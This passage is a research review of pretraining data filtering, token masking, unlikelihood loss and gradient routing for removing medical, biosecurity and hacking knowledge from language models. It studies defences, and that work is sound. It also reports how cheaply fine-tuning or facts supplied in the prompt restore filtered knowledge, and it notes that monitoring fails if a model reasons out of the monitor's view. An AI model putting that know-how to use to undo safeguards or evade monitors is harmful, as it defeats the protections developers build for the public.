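Randomly flipping labels both lets hazardous tokens through and removes harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 tokens are medical, a flip rate of 10% lets about 10 medical tokens into training and removes about 90 harmless ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied only the effect of missed hazards. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to filter out the Spanish, and deliberately left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The model's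 Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories got through. Missed hazards therefore seem to do a lot of damage on their own, though a language is an unusual thing to remove because a few texts reveal much of it.

Real classifiers also make systematic rather than random mistakes. One that fails to recognise a particular disease will probably miss it in every document, and a model could then learn about that disease thoroughly even if the classifier's average error rate is low. Neither experiment tests for this kind of error.

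### Coarse labels and weak labels

The second experiment is relevant to subjects where the autoencoder method might not work, because an autoencoder built on a fairly small model may have many features for medicine but very few for a narrow, dangerous specialism. Rathi and Radford therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4 to label whole documents or single sentences, and gave every token the label of the document or sentence it came from, so even "the" and "for" counted as medical in a medical document.

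Classifiers trained on these coarse labels matched the autoencoder's token labels almost as well as one trained directly on the token labels. The filters built from them were also slightly worse, and the gap widened as the trained models grew. Coarse labels presumably do little harm because a word like "for" appears in both kinds of document, so its labels largely cancel out, while "catheter" nearly always appears in a medical one. This makes coarse labels useful to anyone who can describe a hazard well enough to sort sentences but has no features for it.

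In the third experiment, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on models with only 13 million parameters, using up to half of the labelled data. They used these classifiers to label the other half, then trained a probe on the final, much larger pair of models with those labels. The probe did better than the weak classifiers at labelling tokens but consistently did worse at labelling documents. Part of the reason may be that each document supplies only one document label but hundreds of token labels.

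This matters because Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer training the world's most capable model has no better model to do the labelling. For that developer, any usable classifier would have to outperform the model that labelled its training data.

### Where to set the threshold

Rathi and Radford usually chose the threshold with the highest F1, but they also tested much lower ones. They argue that a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, leaving enough for a sufficiently large model to learn its ordinary abilities. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering brought the larger models closer to being poor at medicine and good at everything else, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

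Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computing power. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested their best classifier at low thresholds. A bad classifier would have to remove more harmless text to catch the same share of medical tokens, so the developer would need a still larger model to make up for the loss.

Other researchers have also traded precision for recall. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues, that catches 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of only 44%. Using it removed more than 8% of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi set two thresholds on one document classifier because they used its labels both to filter medical documents out of the training data and to pick the most clearly medical ones. They periodically trained the model against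 those, lowering the probability it gave to their tokens. The table shows both thresholds and the one that gave the highest F1. The precision in the middle row and the F1 scores in the other two are calculated from the remaining figures.

| Purpose | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents out | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Highest F1 | about 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Training against documents | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

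At the threshold with the highest F1, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi accepted many false alarms to avoid that, since a false alarm in filtering only removes some useful text. When they trained against documents, a false alarm would have damaged an ability they wanted to keep, so they used only documents the classifier was very sure about.

Wang and colleagues made a similar choice with toxic language. Their classifier gives each sentence a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which they assign to every token in the sentence. They called sentences above 0.99 definitely toxic and those between 0.0001 and 0.99 possibly toxic. When they only masked the loss, they masked it for both groups. When they trained the model to avoid the flagged tokens, they used only the definitely toxic group, because including the other group made the model slightly worse.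 The highest F1 is a sensible default for comparing classifiers, but a developer should choose a threshold based on how much harm a wrong flag or a missed one would do.

Token labels also matter less when most of a document is about the hazardous subject. In the documents that Glarou and Jaggi trained against, the autoencoder labels mark 71% of tokens as medical. Restricting this training to medical tokens preserved slightly more biology knowledge, but made medical knowledge easier to restore. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that errors in the token labels were partly responsible.

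### Other sources of labels

A list of keywords is the easiest source of token labels. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for Anthropic to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous items. Adding this measure to a trained classifier did not consistently improve the filter, possibly because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Keyword matching also doesn't separate the biological and computing meanings of "virus", and it misses dangerous sentences that contain no listed name.

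Trained classifiers can make much the same mistake when they rely on vocabulary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a classifier that sorts documents into six levels of harm. Of 975 documents the classifier had placed at the most severe level, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless. The false alarms included chemical safety data sheets, source code and pages with words associated with piracy. Of 1,000 documents from the two levels below, only three were severe. A filter built on this classifier would seldom let severe documents through, but most of what it removed from the top level would be harmless.

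Sentence-level classifiers are more selective than filters that remove whole posts. The Reddit posts that Wang and colleagues used had all failed a toxicity filter, but 97 million of their 212 million tokens were in sentences the classifier considered clearly non-toxic. Filtering whole posts would have discarded those tokens. Lee and colleagues also score biology papers for hazard sentence by sentence. But every token in a toxic sentence still gets the same score, so an insult and the "the" in front of it count equally.

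Language models can also label text directly. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label three million web pages, then trained smaller classifiers on some of them. An existing hate-speech model found 29% of the toxic content before this training and 78% after it. These figures treat the language model's labels as correct, so they don't account for any mistakes it made. Glarou and Jaggi checked their language model against 300 documents they had labelled by hand, and it reached an F1 of 0.89. The small classifier they trained on its output scored 0.78 against the language model's labels, so errors entered at both steps.

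A classifier with a high test score does not always make a good filter. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96, ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Yet when they filtered training data with the two combined, the model trained on that data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score. They suspect this happened because Claude had written the test documents, which may have differed from real web pages. Rathi and Radford did find that higher-scoring classifiers made better filters when each flagged 20% of tokens, but they had tested their classifiers on the same kind of text they later filtered.

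Getting a language model to mark individual words is harder. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators on three tasks, including finding translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the humans, though they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. None of the tasks involved dangerous knowledge. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two attempts to identify the harmful words in a response. In one, GPT-4o-mini deleted words to make a harmful response harmless, and the deleted words were labelled harmful. The other compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model assigned to each word. Both methods were too unreliable to use.

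A much simpler rule did best in that study. It labels every content word in a harmful response as harmful and every function word, such as "the" or "for", as harmless. In "The doctor prescribed aspirin for pain", it would label "doctor", "prescribed", "aspirin" and "pain" as harmful. The rule may be good enough for stopping a harmful response partway through, as the study aimed to do, but as a training filter it would remove many ordinary words.

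*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes labels made for the same purpose. The method finds the first token at which a response becomes unsafe and marks everything from there to the end. To find that token, it has a model continue the response from each point and checks how often the continuation turns harmful. A second model then judges the text up to that point on its own, because a model can write a harmful continuation of harmless text. The starting point is enough for a system that has to stop a response, but someone filtering training text would also need to know where the harmful span ends, which these labels don't show.

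### Related tokens and influential ones

Nearly all of these methods label text by what it says or is about, so they can miss influential tokens that don't look hazardous. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap in their own classifier and suggest selecting tokens by their estimated effect on an ability instead.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for making such estimates, reports a small test of this idea. The test used a seven-billion-parameter model that was originally trained on strongly filtered data and then fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget sets. It estimated how much each of these tokens had contributed to the model's answers on biosecurity questions. Filtering out tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering out random tokens. This shows that the estimates identify tokens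 that matter. But a topic classifier would probably beat random filtering too, so the comparison doesn't measure how many influential tokens such a classifier misses.

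## Filtering whole documents or single tokens before training

Once a classifier has labelled a corpus, a developer can drop every document it flags or cut only the flagged tokens. Dropping documents is simpler, and researchers have tried it on biological hazards in models with billions of parameters. Cutting tokens could preserve the harmless text in the same documents, but the main experiment comparing the two methods was on medicine and used much smaller models.

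### Documents caught by a word list

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter from the WMDP forget set for biology. They used a language model to list key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 papers in that set. The first stage searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This search takes almost no compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The second stage passes the rest to a classifier, which keeps documents that use the terms harmlessly. They trained this classifier on 198,184 documents, including hazardous papers and general biology papers that experts had labelled.

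They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from a general web collection. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, included more instructional and specialist text. The two filters differed only in this phase.

| Filter | Main-phase documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (word list alone throughout) | 8.42% | 9.36% |
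| Weak (word list, plus the classifier during annealing) | 8.42% | 4.96% |

The classifier cleared almost half of the annealing documents that the word list had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute they used for training.

The researchers revised the WMDP biology questions before testing their models, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, close to the 50% at which they had stopped training their unfiltered model. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability after the question. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version,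 they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes hidden states on the forget set away from their original direction.

Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability on 53 MMLU subjects or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Their separate biology score covers school and college biology but leaves out virology and medical genetics, which overlap heavily with WMDP. Leaving out virology makes sense if a developer wants to remove that knowledge, but RMU did the most damage there, so these scores could not show whether filtering does the same.

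### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues used their small classifier for weapons content to drop every document that scored above a chosen harm threshold, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that it contained as many documents as the unfiltered data.

The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Its scores on harmless science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

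The unfiltered model had learned little of this material, so the filter had little to remove. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may also come from tricks that require no dangerous knowledge, such as choosing the longest answer. When Chen and colleagues set stricter thresholds, they mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the hazard. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of text they removed, so readers can't tell how much training data they had to remove to get the one-third reduction.

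### Cutting out tokens

Rathi and Radford compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens in experiments on making models forget medicine while keeping biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some trained on all the text, and others trained without the medical documents. Two further groups filtered tokens, one by masking and the other by removal, which replaces each medical token with the "hidden" marker.

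Tokens might be a better unit to filter than documents because filtering them can remove less harmless text. Suppose a developer wants to remove medical content from a corpus of two 100-token documents, one with 50 medical tokens and the other with 10. Dropping the first document removes 50 of the 60 medical tokens, along with 50 harmless ones. To remove the last 10, the developer has to drop the second document too, which removes another 90 harmless tokens. A perfect token filter would remove only the 60 medical tokens.

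Real token filters make mistakes, so Rathi and Radford tested whether token filtering keeps its advantage over document filtering despite them. They varied the thresholds of both classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. For the same rise in loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering.

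Rathi and Radford's way of measuring loss favours token filtering, however. They removed non-medical tokens from the medical test using the same autoencoder method that had supplied the token classifier's labels. The token filter therefore targeted much the same tokens that the test counted, whereas the document filter was based on Claude's judgement of whole documents. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem, that masking has an advantage in any test based on loss because it acts directly on the loss. This is one reason they also used exams and written answers.

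### Reading a compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own, because it doesn't show how much ability the model has lost. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training. To find the second quantity, they train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each model's medical loss against its compute on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, so they find the filtered model's loss on this line and read off the corresponding compute.

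The table gives an invented example with three unfiltered models.

| Unfiltered model | Training compute | Medical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 4.00 |
| Medium | 10 | 3.20 |
| Large | 100 | 2.56 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the unfiltered model's loss by a fifth, from 3.20 at 10 units to 2.56 at 100. Suppose a filtered model trained with 100 units ends with a loss of 3.00. On logarithmic scales, 3.00 is 29% of the way from 3.20 to 2.56, so the unfiltered model would reach it with 10^1.29, or about 19.5, units. The slowdown is 100/19.5, or about 5. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that raising it by only 0.44 is equivalent to wasting four fifths of the compute.

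For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown in medicine was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal does about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

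The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably comes from extending the line well below the sizes of the models used to fit it. It is a rough estimate of a very large effect. The figure of 30 is more reliable because it falls within the range of models trained.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with size than the filtered ones did. This is encouraging for developers, whose models are much larger than any in the experiment.

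The slowdown also depends on when filtering starts. In models with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that filtering was roughly ten times less effective when masking began 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. They see an advantage in this result, because a developer could train the withheld knowledge back into a copy of the model for trusted users fairly efficiently, without starting from scratch.

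### Exams and written answers

The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the US exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Models trained with either method scored equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-science subjects.

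These results agree with the loss measurements on which filter is stronger, but they can't confirm by how much. Once a model is guessing on a multiple-choice exam, its score can't fall much further, so a 30-fold slowdown and a 7,000-fold slowdown can produce similar scores.

Written answers leave more room for differences. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. According to the paper's main text, answers after token filtering were four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. But according to the caption of the accompanying figure, they were three times less relevant and coherent and up to twenty times less correct.

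The caption's "up to" may refer to the worse of the two token methods, but the paper does not explain the difference. Ratios like these are also unstable when very few answers are correct. If an unfiltered model got 40 of 100 answers right, a filtered model that got four right would be ten times worse, and one that got two right would be twenty times worse. In either case, token filtering clearly lowered accuracy, and document filtering had a milder effect.

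Some of the answers were irrelevant or repeated the same phrase. Others were false but fluent enough that a user might believe them. One suggested that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. On everyday instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did very slightly worse than the unfiltered one, although this comparison rests on a single training run.

### Training the knowledge back in

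Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their own models, training for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the unlearning methods tested. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. A filtered model has to learn the hazardous knowledge, while a model that has only been taught to suppress it can recover it with little prompting.

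Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. They used whichever learning rate reached that loss in the fewest steps, as a determined attacker would. The table shows how much text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token masking | 3 |
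| Token removal | 13 |

RMU raised the initial loss to about three times that of token removal, but most of the increase disappeared within a few steps. A high loss immediately after treatment is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will last.

Document filtering looks much less impressive here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in model size, subject and the unlearning method used for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers, while Rathi and Radford measured loss. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

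O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter with misinformation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set to be false and mixed the results into the annealing data. This did no better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, even though the papers were meant to contain no correct dangerous facts. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. Text can apparently raise a hazard score without stating the hazardous knowledge, and a filter that detects only that knowledge would let such text through.

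### Filtering viral proteins

Protein language models are trained on strings of amino acids instead of words. Developers hide some of the amino acids in a protein and train the model to predict them. Biologists then use the model to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their filters removed whole proteins, much as a document filter removes whole texts. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins, along with closely related proteins from other organisms, because these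 might have taught the model much the same thing.

Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, as it had with medical text. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models rank mutations by their effect and calculated how closely each ranking matched laboratory measurements, with 1 as perfect agreement. The table shows how much the agreement improved from the smallest model to the largest. The filtered models in the table were trained without any viral proteins.

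| Proteins | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models kept almost all the benefit of scale for other proteins but only about a third of it for viral ones. This effect was very selective, but it was concentrated in retroviruses. Among the viral families with enough test examples to count, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the largest model's loss of ability to predict viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the study could show a clear decline in the ability to rank mutations. An average over all viruses makes the safeguard look broader than it was.

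The filtering was also cheap to undo. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics chip and cost $47 to $79. Performance on other proteins fell slightly, by much less than the gain on viral proteins.

Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50 by one estimate, which would hardly deter anyone. The main obstacles are finding a suitable dataset and knowing how to use it, so a filter protects a model more when the material it removes is hard to obtain.

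The two studies found opposite trends in how recovery changes with scale. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford used more text for larger models. The amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery can increase with model size and still be a smaller share of the original training if the original training increases faster.

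### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a similar comparison for a model with about three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from training because it planned to release the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

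Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model fails roughly twice as often as the uncut version but is still far better at hacking than K3.

According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security content scattered through general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The company removed both kinds of material and kept the general coding tasks.

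None of these accounts specifies the unit Moonshot removed or the share of the training text it removed. Moonshot presumably dropped whole tasks from reinforcement learning, but it could have dropped documents, passages or single tokens from the training text. The result therefore provides no evidence about which unit works better.

The effect was small, probably in part because many of the skills needed to attack software are also needed to write and repair it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the company's argument that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, so a more drastic cut would also have hurt defenders.

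The timing of the cuts may also matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier places the cuts in the later stages of training, so K3 had already gone through its main training by then. If Rathi and Radford's result on late filtering also holds for a model this large, the cuts came too late to have their full effect.

Outside researchers can now test how easily the missing skill returns, because Moonshot has released the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Few developers publish a comparison with and without filtering. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open model, but that disclosure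 doesn't show how much difference the filter made.

### Larger models, rarer hazards and facts in the prompt

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. Their results suggest that filtering works better as models grow, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than seven billion parameters to test this.

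The advantage of token filtering may also depend on the subject. Medical words are scattered across most of Rathi and Radford's documents, which puts a document filter at a disadvantage. If a hazard appears mainly in a small number of specialist papers, dropping them removes much less of the useful data. Token filtering could still save the harmless sentences in those papers. Lee and colleagues roughly estimate that such sentences make up more than half of the WMDP biology forget set. But the gain would probably be smaller than it was for medicine.

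Neither document filtering nor token filtering helps much when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the biology forget set. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection across most attacks. No combination protected against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

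How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the person can't understand the paper and the model can explain it.

The weakness can be useful when a model runs only on its developer's computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a database that only trusted users can search. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject before it could help with a dangerous request, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect the danger. This would help only if the model does that reasoning in text the monitor can read.

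## Keeping flagged text in training without teaching the model to produce it

Filtering out a flagged passage removes everything the model could have learned from it, including how to recognise the hazard when a user brings it up. Other methods keep the flagged text in training and change what the model learns from it. One trains the model to use flagged tokens as context but not to generate them. Another stores what the model learns from flagged text in a small set of parameters that the developer can later delete. A third trains the model to give hazardous answers only when the input contains a marker that only the provider can add. All of these methods still need labels, and a wrong label does more harm in some than in others.

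### Reading a token without writing it

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Each token gets a label l, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it isn't. The loss for a text is

loss = −Σₜ [ (1 − lₜ) × log p(xₜ) + lₜ × f(xₜ) ]

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave the token after reading everything before it. Low-risk tokens keep their ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens, the developer chooses the function f. In the masked version f is 0, which is plain loss masking. In the unlikelihood version f is log(1 − p), so the loss grows as the flagged token becomes more probable, and training pushes that probability down.

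The two versions treat false positives very differently. With unlikelihood, the downward push on a token's raw score equals the probability the model already gave it. The table shows this push for two words from the aspirin sentence and for a word that is almost certain, such as the last word of a set phrase.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss if flagged | Downward push if flagged |
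|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| for | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| end of a set phrase | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training has little effect on "aspirin", because the model already gives it a low probability. It pushes down hardest on the tokens with the highest probability, and many of those are ordinary function words. If a classifier wrongly flags "for", masking only removes one training signal that many other texts also provide, while unlikelihood trains the model against a correct prediction.

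### What toxic Reddit posts taught a model

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data, so it had seen little of it. They took a copy saved near the end of training and repeated the last 4 billion tokens with about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit posts mixed in, roughly 5% of the total. The masked version masked the 34 million tokens rated definitely toxic and the 81 million rated possibly toxic, while the unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens.

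They compared the results with those of three other models: the original OLMo 1B, a model trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences, and a model trained on all the posts in the ordinary way. To measure how well each model recognised toxicity, they trained a simple classifier on its hidden states to separate toxic online comments from harmless ones. To measure how much toxic text each model produced, they had it continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with an automatic tool.

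Ordinary training on the posts made the model's writing much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG avoided most of this increase and recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model. The original OLMo 1B wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Training on only the harmless sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences, not from greater familiarity with Reddit.

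The advantage survived instruction tuning on 150,000 examples. In shorter runs with up to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked version got better at recognition as the number of toxic tokens grew, and its toxic output rose much less than with ordinary training. Those runs used a single random seed. The recognition test also measures only whether a classifier can read toxicity from the model's hidden states, so a model could pass it and still respond badly to an abusive user.

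Unlikelihood training made the model worse at predicting harmless text. The table gives each model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on posts and documents it had not seen; lower is better. Dolma is the collection OLMo was trained on.

| Model | Harmless Reddit text | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 18.78 | not given |
| Harmless Reddit sentences only | 17.19 | 10.82 |
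| All posts, ordinary loss | 17.41 | 10.83 |
| SLUNG, masked | 17.14 | 10.82 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 17.91 | 10.83 |

Neither version damaged the model's predictions of ordinary documents. On harmless Reddit text, masking did as well as training on the harmless sentences alone, but unlikelihood produced only slightly more than half of masking's improvement over the original model, even though the researchers penalised only sentences the classifier had flagged with very high confidence. They suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general. This is consistent with using sentence-level labels, since penalising a whole sentence also penalises words that are common in harmless posts.

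### Learning facts about people without naming them

A second experiment used more exact labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers in TOFU, the question-and-answer benchmark about fictitious authors, and marked only the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model the questions and had GPT-4o judge its replies. The test stands in for copyrighted material, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce.

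| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model produced so many names because it copied them from the questions. After masking, the model mostly wrote "she" or "he" instead. For example, it answered a question about what the invented novelist Roshni Rahman was best known for by stating that she wrote chick lit. Masking made names rare just by removing the reward for writing them, without penalising them. It also reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter.

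Unlikelihood did no worse than masking here. One likely reason is that a name is easy to label exactly, so few harmless tokens received the penalty.

These results also limit what SLUNG can do about dangerous knowledge. With toxic language, the hazard is the wording, so the developer wants a model that recognises an insult without repeating it. The hazard of a weapon or a pathogen lies in the facts, and the masked model still learned many of them from the tokens around the names. Rathi and Radford also used masking, but to remove medical ability. It worked because their classifier flagged most of the medical tokens in a passage, which left few informative tokens nearby to learn from. Whether masking preserves or removes knowledge therefore depends on how many of the related tokens the labels cover.

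### Confining what a model learns to removable parameters

In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the model learns to predict flagged text, but this learning can change only a chosen part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

Gradient routing is possible because training has two stages. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and predicts each token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter should change. Gradient routing doesn't change the forward pass, so the whole network contributes to every prediction. In the backward pass, it multiplies some of the changes by a mask, usually 0 or 1. For a flagged token, the mask blocks most changes outside the removable part. In the full procedure, which Cloud and colleagues call expand, route, ablate, they add extra neurons to the network, route what it learns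 from flagged tokens into those neurons, and then delete them.

In their first language experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed everything it learned about predicting the word "California" into one number in its hidden states. Related knowledge gathered in the same place, although the researchers had routed only "California". Afterwards, the words most strongly linked to that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

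The removable neurons pick up knowledge even from text that nobody flagged, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose labelled medical texts have taught these neurons to predict "pain" after "aspirin for". When the model later trains on an unlabelled medical text, the neurons are active and already predict "pain" well. A predictable token changes a model less than a surprising one, so the rest of the network has little left to learn.

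Absorption matters most when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as hazardous. These stories made up 20% of the training data. When they labelled every hazardous story, filtering gave the most lasting removal. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both immediately and after retraining on 64 hazardous stories. An older method, with separate modules for hazardous and other stories, failed as soon as labels were missing. Its removable module ran only on labelled stories, so it could not absorb anything from the unlabelled ones.

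Gradient routing also made the model worse at harmless stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. Cloud and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger test, where they trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 common tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The model was usable again after 32 steps of repair on web text. After the repair and some retraining on two of the biology papers, its loss was still 0.18 higher on the papers than before the deletion, and only 0.03 higher on web text.

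The increase on the papers was nearly the same, 0.17, when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement. Routing a short list of common words had therefore affected how well the model predicted other words in the papers. None of the 20 words is dangerous in itself, and several are central to school biology, so this is also a warning that a crude label can affect more than the tokens it marks.

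### How little leaks from unlabelled text

Shilov and colleagues revised the method and called their version selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the signals that pass through a few layers, which also distorts the changes to parameters further back and lets some knowledge of the flagged text into parameters that should not hold it. Selective gradient masking instead blocks changes to the parameters themselves, in every layer. It sorts training text into three groups.

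| Training text | Removable parameters during prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled hazardous | Active | Removable ones only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Active | All |
| Confidently labelled harmless | Set to zero | All except the removable ones |

The last group trains the model to work without its removable part, so deleting that part does less damage. The middle group lets a developer leave doubtful text unlabelled, whereas a filter must either keep or drop each text.

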